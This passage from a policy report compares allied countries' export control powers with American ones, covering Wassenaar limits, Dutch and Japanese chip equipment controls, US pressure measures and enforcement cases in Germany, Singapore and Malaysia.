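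Those laws are often much narrower than the American ones. In its early 2025 study of allies' legal powers, CSIS found that no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The European Union and its members have no counterpart to the Entity List and must use sanctions to restrict a particular company. Japan has a list of restricted buyers, but it covers only those involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. When the study was published, no ally had publicly placed such controls on China's AI and chip companies, but Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

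Bosch subsidiaries, for example, sold German-made products to Huawei for four years, and BIS and the Justice Department pursued the violations under American law. Germany had no list of its own that included Huawei for its officials to enforce.

Most allies built their export control systems around international agreements meant to stop the spread of weapons. The broadest, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adds items to its control list only if every member agrees, including Russia. Adding an item can take up to three years even when things go well, longer than Nvidia usually takes to replace a generation of chips. The arrangement also rules out controls aimed at a particular country.

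Allies can act outside these agreements when they want to. In 2023, the Netherlands introduced its own license requirement for some advanced chipmaking equipment, using a public security provision of EU law. Japan imposed controls on 23 types of equipment the same year under a 1949 law. CSIS therefore concludes that missing legal powers only partly explain why allied controls are weaker, and that enforcement capacity and willingness also matter. Allies that impose controls risk retaliation from China, whose ambassador to the Netherlands warned before the Dutch rules that "China won't just swallow this".

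The United States is trying both to help other governments and to pressure them. A House bill described by FDD Action would send more export control officers to American embassies to inspect buyers and work with local authorities. The MATCH Act, one of the export control bills in the December 2026 defense bill, is meant to push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, according to a July article from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it might downgrade a country's status in the American export control system if the country tolerated evasion.

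Pressure can make a government more willing to act, but its police still need an offense to charge. Singapore's police, for example, investigated Alice Huang over suspected false declarations but found too little evidence. Malaysia takes a simpler approach by requiring notice of shipments of American AI chips. If customs officers find the 100 servers from Johor on a dock and nobody has given notice, they can act under Malaysian law without proving who the buyer in Shenzhen is or what the distributor knew about American rules.
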